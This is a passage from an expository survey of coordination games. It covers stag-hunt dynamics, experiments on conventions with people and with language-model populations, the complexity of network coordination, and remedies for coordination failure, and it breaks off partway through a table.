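In the two-box game described earlier, players had to toss a coin after each mismatch because nothing else could separate them. Here the random samples separate them. In games with two options, any gap in what people see is enough to end such cycles eventually, so limited information helps people coordinate.

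### Why hare outlasts stag

In the stag hunt described earlier, a player should hunt stag only if the other player is more than 2/3 likely to do so. Someone who knows of five past choices therefore hunts stag if at least four of them were stag, since three out of five is only 60 percent.

If everyone hunts hare, four people must hunt stag by mistake before anyone can have a good reason to join them. If everyone hunts stag, two people hunting hare by mistake are enough to make someone who knows about both switch to hare. When mistakes happen 1 percent of the time, the chance that four given choices are all mistakes is 1 in 100 million, while for two it is 1 in 10,000. The population can move in either direction, but it leaves stag far more easily than hare, so it spends nearly all its time hunting hare. This imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer.

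Young calls an equilibrium that survives in this way "stochastically stable". In symmetric games with two options, it is the risk-dominant equilibrium, but this doesn't always hold with more options.

The prediction also depends on mistakes being about equally common under both conventions. Suppose dissatisfied hare hunters try stag 10 percent of the time, while satisfied stag hunters try hare only 0.5 percent of the time. Four mistakes by hare hunters (1 in 10,000) are then more likely than two by stag hunters (1 in 40,000), so the stag convention lasts longer. The result also changes if people can switch together. In the model in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015), groups can switch jointly when that benefits their members, and the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists.

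### How long the long run is

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, also found that rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. In their model, whichever option currently does better spreads through the population, while random mistakes, or mutations, keep disturbing this process. People respond to what the whole population is doing, not to a small sample.

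A common objection is that this could take too long to matter. Suppose 30 people all hunt stag, and each makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. About ten of them must hunt hare by mistake in the same round before the others want to follow. This happens roughly once in four trillion rounds, which is more than seven million years at one round a minute. Until then, the population keeps whichever convention it happened to reach first.

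Short memories make the wait much shorter. With samples of five, two mistakes can be enough to overturn stag, however many people there are. Larger samples make both conventions harder to leave:

| Encounters in a sample | Mistakes needed to leave hare | Mistakes needed to leave stag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 |

In 1993 the economist Glenn Ellison gave another reply, in which people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 30 stag hunters stand in a circle and each responds to the two people beside them. If two neighbours hunt hare by mistake, each sees one hare hunter and one stag hunter, so both stick with hare. The people on either side of the pair now see a hare hunter too, so they switch to hare. Two neighbours make this mistake together about once in 330 rounds, and everyone is then hunting hare within another 14 rounds.

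A cluster of stag hunters can't spread in the same way. The people at its edges have only one stag hunter among their two neighbors, which is too few, so they go back to hare. Local interaction therefore speeds up the move to the risk-dominant convention but not the move away from it.

### Agreeing on a name

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether a population could agree on something when no option was better than another. They showed online players a picture of a face and asked them to name it. In each round, two partners earned 50 cents each if they typed the same name and lost 25 cents each if they didn't, though nobody could go into debt. Players then saw their partner's answer and moved on to a new partner. They didn't know how many people were playing and got no reward for agreeing as a group.

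In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name had spread to more than 60 percent of players by round 12, and everyone was using it by round 22. Groups of 48 also settled on one name. One group of 96 took about as long to agree as the groups of 24, although nobody could have met more than about a third of the others in the 30 or so rounds. Afterwards, everyone in these groups who answered a survey knew the winning name, but not how many people were using it.

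When people could meet only the same four others, they often started matching sooner, but the group never settled on one name. After 25 rounds they matched less than 75 percent of the time, and only about a third of the group used the most popular name. Small clusters had settled on their own names and had little reason to give them up.

This seems to contradict Ellison's result that local interaction speeds up convergence. Centola and Baronchelli point out that the earlier models had two options with different payoffs, so one could steadily displace the other. In the naming game, every name has the same payoff, and neighbouring clusters can stop each other from spreading.

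### Overturning a name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of game to study how a convention changes. They placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers' confederates began using a different one and never switched.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the population, an average of 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name spread to most of the other players.

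The researchers had predicted this threshold with a model based on Young's. Each person chooses the name they have seen most often in their last M encounters, where M is the length of their memory. A longer memory makes the convention harder to overturn:

| Encounters remembered | Minority needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | Just over 10% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 100 | 40% |

Suppose a quarter of people use the new name. Someone who remembers four encounters has about a 5 percent chance of having seen the new name in most of them. For someone who remembers twelve, the chance is about 1.4 percent, and for someone who remembers a hundred, it is practically zero. So people with short memories are more likely to switch by chance, and others then see the new name more often.

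Centola and colleagues estimated that players remembered about twelve encounters, because that value correctly predicted about 80 percent of their choices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when nearly everyone is using the same name, almost any memory length predicts most choices. The researchers also inferred memory from behaviour instead of varying it, so the experiment doesn't show that people with longer memories would have resisted a minority of 25 percent.

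The researchers don't expect 25 percent to be a universal threshold either. In their model, if the new option has twice the payoff of the old one, a minority of less than 10 percent can change the convention.

### Language models with a fixed memory

Experimenters can set how many encounters a language model remembers by leaving older ones out of the prompt, but they can't easily set this for a person. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game with ten letters. Each copy saw only its last five encounters. With three of the four models tested, the copies had agreed on a letter by about round 15. With Llama 3, even a population of 200 agreed.

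The winning letter was often predictable, but not from a single copy's choices. When the only options were Q and M, copies with no history chose each about half the time. Yet M won in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. It also won 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 40 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 8 percent of the time.

In Llama 3.1, the bias appeared once a copy had two encounters in its memory. A copy that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. The bias therefore came from how the model responded to its history, and such small differences build up as copies interact repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer memory would have weakened the bias.

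Memory length also didn't determine how large a minority was needed to overturn a convention. With a memory of five, a population of 24 Claude copies switched when five committed copies pushed for the other letter. Llama 2 needed 16 to overturn M and 11 to overturn Q, while Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed copies. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models switched with a committed minority of 20 percent, five needed 30 percent or more, and two didn't switch at any size tested.

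Some of the models in that study needed no memory to agree. With five of them, the players in all of the first twenty encounters matched by choosing the first name in the list. The order of the list had served as a focal point. Flint Ashery and colleagues had prevented this by shuffling the options for each copy of the model.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied the length of memory across 432 games. In each game, 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among ten letters, with memories of two, five or ten encounters. Each copy could meet only three others. Some networks had short paths between all the copies, while others had more separate clusters. The table shows how often pairs matched in the last 50 of 1,600 encounters.

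| Encounters remembered | Short paths | More clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Copies with longer memories matched less often, and more rival letters survived in both kinds of network. The copies mostly chose the letter their recent partners had chosen most often, so a longer memory probably kept them responding to letters their neighbours had already dropped.

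Longer memory had a less consistent effect on speed. In networks with short paths, increasing memory from two encounters to ten raised the average time to settle from 419 encounters to 615. In clustered networks it cut the time from 926 to 190, but only because the copies stopped changing sooner while still divided among several letters.

These results come from one model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of its decisions to two other models, and each made the same choice about 95 percent of the time, but the researchers didn't run whole populations of those models. Nobody has run an equivalent test on people while controlling how much each person remembered.

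### When short memory leads to a worse outcome

Short memory seems to help a population agree on a convention when all the options are equally good. When one option is safer, short memory also makes the population more likely to settle on it, even if everyone would prefer the other.

Suppose 20 percent of a large population hunts hare. Anyone who knew this would hunt stag, because the other 80 percent is more than the 2/3 needed to make stag the better choice. But someone who sees only five people has a 26 percent chance of finding at least two hare hunters among them, and will then hunt hare. If everyone chooses this way, the share hunting hare rises to 26 percent, then 39 percent, and eventually 100 percent. With samples of five, hare takes over from any starting share above about 13 percent, whereas with full information it would need more than 33 percent.

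The analysis in *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) implies that only hare can last in this stag hunt if mistakes are rare and people see three others or fewer. With samples of four or more, stag can last too.

Here a computational limit explains a failure to coordinate, because relaxing the limit would let the population keep the better convention. But it doesn't explain every move to hare. Dal Bó and colleagues studied a stag hunt with the same threshold, and 56 percent of students chose hare in the first period, so even full information would have pushed them towards hare.

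Short memory can also prevent agreement when only some people have it. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023) shows that a population can keep mismatching indefinitely if some people rely on a few past choices and others on large samples. In the stag hunt, suppose 55 percent of people know about only two past choices, while the rest know exactly what share of the population hunts hare. That share can then stay at 18 percent. About a third of the people with small samples see a hare hunter and choose hare, while everyone with full information keeps hunting stag. Two people who meet at random would choose differently about 30 percent of the time, although everyone is choosing the best reply to what they know.

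## Networks where the best arrangement is hard to find

People who copy what they saw in recent encounters can settle on a convention in which everyone makes the same choice. On a network where people want different things, the best arrangement may instead be a mix of choices. Finding it can take more computation than any person or machine could manage, so the difficulty comes from the problem as well as from people's own limits.

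### Fast and slow problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size, such as its square or cube. Checking every possibility doesn't meet this standard. If each person in a network has two options, five people have 32 possible arrangements and 38 people have about 275 billion. A computer that checks a billion arrangements a second would need less than five minutes for 38 people, but about 40 trillion years for 100.

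Some problems can be solved quickly without this search. For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly despite decades of work.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the cases people meet are easy. A computer can still solve small cases by searching all the possible arrangements, and a good arrangement may be easy to find even when the best one is not.

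### Five people and two languages

In *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) study the language game, which is like Battle of the Sexes on a network. Each person chooses one language to use with all their neighbours (the people they are linked to) and earns points from each neighbour who chooses the same language. People belong to one of two groups, and in the interesting cases each group prefers a different language.

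Suppose Ann and Alan each earn 9 points for every acquaintance they share English with and 1 for every acquaintance they share French with. Bob, Beth and Ben each earn 2 for English and 8 for French. Ann, Alan and Bob all know one another, Bob also knows Beth, and Beth also knows Ben.

| Speak English | Speak French | Total points | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | – | 48 | Yes |
| – | Everyone | 52 | Yes |
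| Ann, Alan | Bob, Beth, Ben | 50 | Yes |
| Ann, Alan, Bob | Beth, Ben | 56 | No |

None of the other 28 arrangements is an equilibrium or totals more than 44.

The arrangement worth 56 doesn't last, because Bob earns 4 by speaking English with Ann and Alan and could earn 8 by speaking French with Beth. If he switches, Ann and Alan lose 9 each and the total falls to 50. Nobody then wants to switch, even though the total would be 52 if everyone spoke French.

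The arrangement worth 50 also has the highest potential, which is a single score for the whole network. When one person switches language, the potential changes by exactly as much as that person's payoff, so it rises by 4 when Bob moves to French. If the potential is set to 0 when everyone speaks English, it is 2 when everyone speaks French and 8 for the split. Deligkas and colleagues note that models of populations whose members occasionally make mistakes tend to predict the outcome with the highest potential in the long run. In this network, that outcome is neither the best arrangement nor the best equilibrium.

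### What a computer can find

In pure coordination games on networks, which here include the language game, the highest total and the highest potential are both tractable. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, prove this by turning the search into a problem about cutting links:

1. Add two imaginary people, one who always speaks English and one who always speaks French, and link everyone to both.
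2. Give each link a cost, chosen so that a cheaper set of cuts corresponds to a higher total.
3. Find the cheapest set of links whose removal separates the two imaginary people. Everyone still connected to the English speaker speaks English, and the rest speak French.

Fast algorithms for finding a minimum cut have existed for decades. They require that no link between real people has a negative weight, which is always true when neighbours gain by matching.

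Finding the best equilibrium is much harder, because everyone must also be willing to stay with their choice. Deligkas and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in the language game unless everyone is content with the same favourite or each group gets nothing from the other group's language.

The proof builds a network from another hard problem, which is to pick the fewest people such that every committee on a list, each with three members, includes at least one of them. The network contains all the committee members and a go-between for each committee. Two large clusters, one speaking English and one speaking French, influence each go-between almost equally, so a go-between will speak English only if at least one of the committee's three members does. The total is highest when all the go-betweens speak English, but the members prefer French, and each one who speaks English lowers the total.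 The best equilibrium therefore has the fewest English-speaking members needed to include at least one from every committee. A fast way to find this equilibrium would also be a fast way to solve the committee problem.

Real networks rarely look like this, and on some networks the best equilibrium is easy to find. If people are connected in a line, for example, a computer can find it by working from one end to the other, however long the line is. The game also always has two obvious equilibria, in which everyone speaks the same language.

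Even so, Deligkas and colleagues question whether an equilibrium is a plausible prediction if nobody could find it in a reasonable time. Schelling's focal points depend on people recognising the candidate arrangements. Trust and common knowledge of the payoffs wouldn't help a group reach an arrangement that none of its members can find, though the group might still settle for an obvious one that is nearly as good.

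### Choosing differently from one's neighbours

In an anti-coordination game, neighbours gain by making different choices, as when nearby radio stations need different channels. If there are only two channels, three stations that are all near one another can't all differ, so at least two must clash. In a large network, avoiding a clash in one place can force one elsewhere, and the problem is to decide where to put the unavoidable clashes.

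Maximising the total payoff or the potential is NP-hard in these games. If payoffs can vary from link to link, even finding one equilibrium is intractable, whereas in a pure coordination game everyone can choose the same option. This difference disappears in networks where people fall into two sets with links only between the sets, because swapping the names of the options for one set turns the game into pure coordination.

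Deligkas and colleagues conclude that people should find it easier to coordinate when they gain by matching, as with technical standards, than when they gain by differing, as when only one neighbour needs to provide a public good. They leave it to experimenters to test this.

### Colouring a network

Kearns, Suri and Montfort, in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, had 55 students at the University of Pennsylvania play an anti-coordination game in January 2006. In each trial, 38 students held positions in a network and had five minutes to choose colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. They could choose from only as many colours as the network required. They could change colour at any time but couldn't talk, and they earned $5 if they succeeded.

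Groups solved 31 of the 38 trials, half of them within 44 seconds. The table counts each failure as 300 seconds. Its last column shows the average number of colour changes a simple computer rule needed.

| Network | Colours | Trials solved | Average seconds | Changes by computer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 shortcuts | 2 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 shortcuts | 2 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
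| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Hubs, two links per newcomer | 3 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
| Hubs, three links per newcomer | 4 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

In a ring with two colours, a person between a red neighbour and a blue one clashes with one of them whichever colour they choose. Switching colours only moves the clash to the other neighbour, and clashes disappear when two of them meet. Shortcuts across the ring give each person more neighbours to satisfy, but they also shorten the distance a clash has to travel, and groups with shortcuts finished sooner.

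The researchers built the last two networks by adding one person at a time, usually with links to people who already had many. Groups found these hub networks much harder. In some trials the students saw the colours of the whole network instead of only their neighbours'. This helped them with the rings, but they failed all four hub-network trials in which they had the full view. They solved six of the eight in which they saw only their neighbours' colours. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the full view was overwhelming or distracted people from their own part of the task.

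Colouring is intractable in general, even when many more colours are available than necessary, but none of these six networks was hard for a computer. A ring needs only alternating colours. In the hub networks, each new member was linked to only two or three earlier ones, so colouring the members in the order they were added always leaves a colour free. The groups' failures therefore don't show that people struggle with intractable problems.

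The rings were difficult partly because students had to choose between two equally good solutions. Students with a local view often moved towards one colouring and then back towards the other. With a full view, they quickly converged on one. This difficulty looks more like strategic uncertainty than a failure to compute.

### Adding a little randomness

A group can get stuck when nobody can improve their own position alone. Suppose the available colours are red, green and purple, and Ann, who is red, has one neighbour of each colour. She clashes with someone whichever colour she picks. Her green neighbour could switch to purple without causing a clash, and Ann could then end hers by taking green. But the neighbour, who has no clashes, has no reason to switch.

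Some of the students in Pennsylvania seem to have understood this. Kearns and colleagues counted 181 occasions when someone without a clash deliberately created one, and many students said they had done so to break a deadlock.

Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether artificial players could provide this kind of disturbance in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 online networks with 20 positions each. Players switched between orange, green and purple for up to five minutes and saw only their neighbours' colours, according to a Chinese commentary, *局部随机行为机器人可促进人类整体协作* (2017). The paper's supplementary information describes a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as time passed.

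People filled every position in 30 of the networks. In each of the others, simple programs called bots filled three positions. Shirado and Christakis varied where the bots were and how often they chose at random. They found that centrally placed bots with a small amount of randomness cut the median solution time by 55.6 percent and helped most when the problem was hard. These bots also changed how people played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' own neighbours.

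Each kind of bot was tested in only 20 sessions, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. But the bots improved the group's search without giving people more time, memory or reasoning ability. This suggests that a group can fail because of how its members' sensible choices combine, rather than because of any one member. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) reports that randomness also helps when all the players are artificial.

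The right amount of randomness for other situations is less clear. In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Simon Gächter compared the players to stag hunters who have an incentive to go off alone, and suggested testing different positions, amounts of noise and incentives. Random moves could also do harm in a stag hunt, since one person hunting hare by mistake may lead others to give up on the stag.

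### How links make up for errors

In *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) study how much error a network can tolerate in the stag hunt. Each person can join a project or stay out. A person who joins loses θ for each neighbour and gains 1 for each neighbour who also joins, while a person who stays out gets 0. Joining is risk dominant if θ is below 1/2.

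At each step, one randomly chosen person sees what their neighbours are doing and chooses again. The chance of picking the better option depends on how much better it is and on a precision parameter, β. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches an exact best reply. This is similar to quantal response equilibrium, except that people respond to their neighbours' current choices.

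If each of N people has K neighbours, the long-run probability that everyone chooses the risk-dominant option is at least

[1 / (1 + e^(−βK|1/2 − θ|))]^N

With 14 people and a θ of 0.3, a precision of about 12.2 is enough to guarantee that everyone joins 90 percent of the time if each person has two neighbours. A person with that precision picks an option that is better by 0.1 about 77 percent of the time. If each person has four neighbours, a precision of 6.1 is enough, and a person with that precision picks the better option only 65 percent of the time.

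Wang and colleagues also prove that adding any link raises the probability of full coordination on the risk-dominant option. For a given number of links, spreading them evenly is best when people's choices are close to random, and approximately best in very large networks. It is still an open question whether spreading them evenly is always best.

Extra links improve the guarantee only because they raise the stakes, which makes these results less encouraging than they may seem. Payoffs add up over neighbours, so someone with twice as many neighbours has twice as much at stake in each choice. The formula depends only on β times K. If people earned the average over their neighbours instead of the sum, extra links would no longer improve the guarantee.

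The favoured outcome can also be the worse one. If θ is 0.7, everyone would gain if they all joined, but staying out is risk dominant. More links and fewer errors then make it more likely that the whole network stays out, so relaxing the limit on people's precision would make them coordinate more reliably, but on the inefficient equilibrium.

The effect of a network's shape also depends on how people update their choices. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) had people play a stag hunt on a tightly clustered network and on a random one. The clustered network reached the efficient outcome no more often than the random one, although simulations had predicted that it would. The simulations matched the results once they used the rule people actually followed, which was not simply to choose the best reply to the previous round.

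### Whether people struggle where computers do

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, made the most direct comparison. They gave 36 students two tasks on the same 18 networks, with three minutes for each attempt. The tasks were colouring, which is intractable in general, and consensus, in which everyone had to choose the same one of nine colours. A computer controlling the whole network could solve the consensus task instantly.

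The students solved all 18 colouring problems and 17 of the 18 consensus problems. Which task took longer depended on the network. In a chain of six tight clusters, consensus took longer because each cluster quickly agreed on a colour and then had to compete with the others. As the researchers replaced links within clusters with random long-distance ones, consensus became easier and colouring harder. Each colour looked different to different students, so they could not have reached consensus by following a rule like "always choose red".

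Human difficulty therefore didn't follow the computational classification. Judd and colleagues reproduced the pattern with simulated players who picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, or matched the most in the consensus task. Difficulty depended on how well this kind of local adjustment worked on a given network.

The computer rule in the earlier experiment was a worse guide to how hard people would find each network. The ring with two leaders was the hardest of the rings for the rule but the easiest for people. When a clash was unavoidable, the rule picked any colour at random, which could create clashes with many neighbours if it was choosing for a leader. In the exit surveys, 39 responses mentioned trying to avoid clashes with highly connected neighbours.

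*Does communication help people coordinate?* gives further evidence that consensus can be hard for reasons unrelated to computation. In groups of 20 on a network, messages between neighbours did not make agreement more likely, but messages to the whole group did. This held whether or not players preferred different outcomes.

None of this rules out a link between how hard a network is for algorithms and how hard it is for people, because the networks were small and the intractability results concern the worst cases among large ones. A stronger test would compare networks that have the same numbers of people, links and colours but take the best algorithms very different amounts of work. It would also increase the networks' size, to see whether groups slow down faster on those that are harder for algorithms.

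Experimenters would still need to separate the difficulty of finding a solution from the difficulty of coordinating. They could ask one person to colour a whole network alone, which removes any doubt about what others will do. They could also show a group a solution before it starts. If this helped much more on computationally hard networks than on easy ones, that would be good evidence that the difficulty of finding a solution had contributed to the group's failures.

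## Advice, announcements and gradual growth as remedies

On a hard network, a group may fail to coordinate because none of its members can find a good arrangement. In stag hunts and weakest-link games, the best outcome is easy to see in the payoff table, so pointing it out shouldn't help much unless it changes what people expect of one another. Researchers have tried many remedies in these games, and those that work mostly give people better reasons to rely on each other.

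### Messages before the game

In 1992, the economist Russell Cooper and three co-authors let people send messages before playing a stag hunt. The risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice always paid 800, so the risk was worthwhile only for a player who was more than 80 percent sure that the other would take it too. Devetag and Ortmann report that coordination failure was widespread without messages, still considerable when only one player in each pair could send one, and absent when both could.

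After a one-way message, the receiver knows what the sender claims to be planning, but the sender learns nothing about the receiver, which may be why two-way messages worked better. The payoff table stayed the same, so the messages probably helped by changing beliefs rather than by making the game easier to understand.

In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that a message is worthless if the sender would want to send it whatever they were planning. Whether that is so depends on what the safe choice pays:

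| Own payoff | Other takes the risk | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Take the risk | 1,000 | 0 |
| Play safe, game 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Play safe, game 2 | 900 | 700 |

Suppose Ann plans to play safe. In game 1 she earns 800 whatever Bob does, so she has no reason to mislead him. In game 2 she earns 200 more if he takes the risk, so she would like him to believe that she will take it too. Bob can work this out, so he learns nothing from her promise to take the risk.

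Clark, Kay and Sefton used these two games in 2001, and Devetag and Ortmann count the 2001 results with two-way messages as support for Aumann. Game 2 also requires more confidence in the other player (87.5 percent instead of 80). This could explain part of the difference, although people played the two games alike when they couldn't communicate.

Aumann's objection matters only if receivers think about the sender's motives. If Bob takes Ann's promise at face value and she means it, they both earn 1,000, so a limit on Bob's reasoning could make messages more useful. Many senders seem to mean what they say. Devetag and Ortmann describe experiments by Duffy and Feltovich in which people were mostly honest, at least in games that gave them no reason to lie.

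In the weakest-link game, someone planning a middling effort has a reason to exaggerate, because they need everyone else to put in at least as much. Messages can still help. Blume and Ortmann (2007) had every player announce an intended effort before choosing, which quickly brought groups to the best equilibrium. However, *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval, 2012) points out that people didn't always do what they had announced.

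### Leaders whom some people ignore

Coordination is harder when only a leader speaks than when everyone does. In a 2001 experiment that Le Lec and colleagues describe, a leader explained the advantages of the best equilibrium after two rounds. This seemed to help pairs, but the results for groups of ten were less clear.

Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, tested leaders in an especially difficult weakest-link game. Groups of four chose efforts of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and each player earned

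200 + 6 × (lowest effort in the group) − 5 × (own effort)

Choosing 40 instead of 0 gained a player 40 points if everyone else chose 40, but lost 200 if anyone chose 0. The higher effort was worthwhile only if the chance that all three others would choose it was above 5/6. If they acted independently, each had to be about 94 percent likely to choose 40.

Thirty groups played ten rounds without a leader, and by the end the lowest effort had fallen to 0 in 27 of them. One member of each group then led it for ten more rounds. In half of the groups the leader suggested an effort, and in the other half the leader chose first and the others saw the choice. In the first round with a leader, 48 of the 108 people in those 27 groups raised their effort, but by the last round the lowest effort was again 0 in all 27.

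Leaders helped more when they were present from the start. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was above 0 in 9 of 28 groups with a leader, compared with 3 of 35 groups without one. When the groups with a leader lost them and continued playing, the 9 fell to 6 immediately and to 5 by the end.

To see why leaders had so little effect, Dong and colleagues asked followers how they would respond to every possible suggestion or choice. In groups that got a leader who made suggestions after ten rounds, about 30 percent of followers would have chosen 0 in the leader's first round even after a suggestion of 40. If each of three followers has a 30 percent chance of choosing 0, the chance that none does is 34 percent, far below the 83 percent needed. A leader who could calculate perfectly and knew these figures would have chosen 0.

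When leaders suggested an effort above 0, they chose less than they had suggested about 44 percent of the time, which gave followers good reason to be wary. But even a fully honest leader would have lost money on average by choosing more than 0 in the first round, and so would a follower who always matched the leader.

These leaders could suggest only a number. Dong and colleagues note that leaders who could write freely have done better in the same game. Le Lec and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which managers sent messages to groups that had already failed for ten rounds. The messages raised effort more than higher pay alone did, especially when group members could reply.

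### Public and private advice

If players fail to coordinate because they doubt each other, public advice should help more than private advice, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) tested this with 90 students in Rome. The students played a weakest-link game in pairs, with a new partner each round. Each player earned 13 euros if both chose 7 and 7 euros if both chose 1. A player who chose 7 while the partner chose 1 earned 1 euro. Students were paid for one randomly selected round.

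After three rounds, most of the students received a suggestion to choose 7, with a reminder that they would both earn the maximum if they both did so. They received it in one of three ways:

- **Privately:** The suggestion appeared on each student's screen every round, but nobody knew whether others saw it.
- **By exchange:** Each student also had to click to send the suggestion to their partner, and then received the same message and a confirmation that the partner had read theirs.
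- **Publicly:** The experimenter read the suggestion aloud once, before the fourth round.

The students also forecast the average choice in the fourth round.

| Advice | Average forecast | Both partners chose 7, rounds 4–13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 14% |
| Private | 5.5 | 27% |
| Exchanged | 6.2 | 52% |
| Public | 5.9 | 29% |

All three kinds of advice helped, but public advice worked no better than private advice, and exchanging advice worked best. Students who exchanged advice saw it every round, while those who heard it aloud heard it only once. But repetition can't explain the whole difference, because in the fourth round 80 percent of the students who exchanged advice already chose 7, compared with 60 percent of those who heard it aloud.

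The suggestion may have helped some students notice that 7 was the best joint choice. But everyone who received advice got the same suggestion, so its content doesn't explain why exchanging it worked so well. Devetag and colleagues think the exchange made partners feel committed to each other. Their results are a poor test of how many layers of knowledge people need, because students who saw the advice privately seem to have assumed that others had seen it too. The samples were also small, and only 18 students heard the advice aloud.

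Public announcements may matter more in large groups. Devetag and colleagues describe an experiment in which earlier players left advice for later ones. Large groups reached the best equilibrium only when the experimenters read the advice aloud. When members got the same advice on paper and knew that the others had it too, the groups ended up in the worst equilibrium. Members may have doubted whether everyone had read it. In a later experiment, groups of five changed members every round, and a recommendation to choose the highest effort failed both on paper and when read aloud.

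### Growing a group from a pair

Pairs usually reach the best equilibrium if they stay together, so a large group might reach it by starting as a pair. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested this with the same incentives as the original Texas experiment. Two students played for several rounds, and then others joined, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. Everyone knew the timetable in advance.

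In nine groups, newcomers knew the lowest effort in every earlier round. In three others, they waited in another room and knew nothing about how the group had played. Five more groups started with all twelve members. The table shows the lowest effort in each group's fourth round with twelve people.

| How the group formed | Lowest effort in each group |
|---|---|
| Started with twelve | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
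| Grew, newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, newcomers did not know it | 1, 1, 1 |

Gradual growth worked in about half of the groups whose newcomers knew the history. Three of those nine groups reached twelve members with everyone still choosing 7. No group that started large achieved this. When newcomers didn't know the history, the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members.

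A group of twelve has the same payoff table and requires the same reasoning however it formed. Knowing the group's history gives newcomers a reason to expect high effort, and existing members a reason to expect it from newcomers. Growth therefore seems to work by changing beliefs. The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few groups.

Expectations can also make growth fail. In one group, the lowest effort dropped by one level as new people joined. Several members came to expect this and lowered their own effort in advance.

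Managers seem to grow groups too quickly when they set the pace themselves. In a further experiment, Weber let four managers decide when to add people. All four added them too quickly at first, and the lowest effort in their groups fell. Two of them started again more slowly, and in their groups of twelve the lowest effort reached 6 in one and 7 in the other.

### Excluding and fining people who choose low effort

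People outside the laboratory can often avoid unreliable partners. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) let players choose an effort from 1 to 7 and whom to play with, for 30 rounds. Two people played together only if both agreed. A player's pay depended on the lowest effort among the people they played with, and was proportional to how many of them there were.

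Suppose Ann is in a group of eight, where Bob chooses 1 and everyone else chooses 7. If Ann plays with all of them, she earns 10 points. If she excludes Bob, she earns 6/7 of 130, or about 111. If everyone excludes Bob, he earns nothing, so low effort is no longer a safe choice.

In groups of eight, average effort over the 30 rounds was 6.9 when players could choose their partners and 4.0 when they could not, although both sets of groups started at similar levels. In nine of the ten groups with partner choice, everyone was choosing an effort of 7 within the first ten rounds. Partner choice also brought groups of 24 to the best equilibrium, while groups of that size without it never coordinated efficiently.

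Players rarely excluded anyone whose effort at least matched their own. When a player's lowest-effort partner chose less effort than the player did, the player excluded that partner in the next round 38 percent of the time. About 72 percent of those excluded this way then raised their effort. Exclusion soon became almost unnecessary, and by the ninth round at least 94 percent of possible partnerships were in place.

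These results are hard to explain if the complexity of the game causes failures to coordinate. Choosing partners added seven decisions a round in groups of eight and 23 in groups of 24, and it created many more equilibria. Riedl and colleagues showed that a theory like Young's, based on rare mistakes, predicts the lowest effort with or without partner choice. The game became harder to analyse, but people coordinated much better because they could protect themselves from others' low effort and discourage it.

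Fines work in a similar way but were less effective, at least after groups had already failed to coordinate. Le Lec and colleagues had 256 students in Jena play eight rounds in groups of eight, and average effort had dropped to about 2 by the end. For the next eight rounds, members of some groups could impose fines, paying 10 cents for each 20-cent fine. In other groups, members could send points that expressed disapproval but did not affect pay.

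| Second half of the experiment | Average effort, round 9 | Average effort, round 16 |
|---|---|---|
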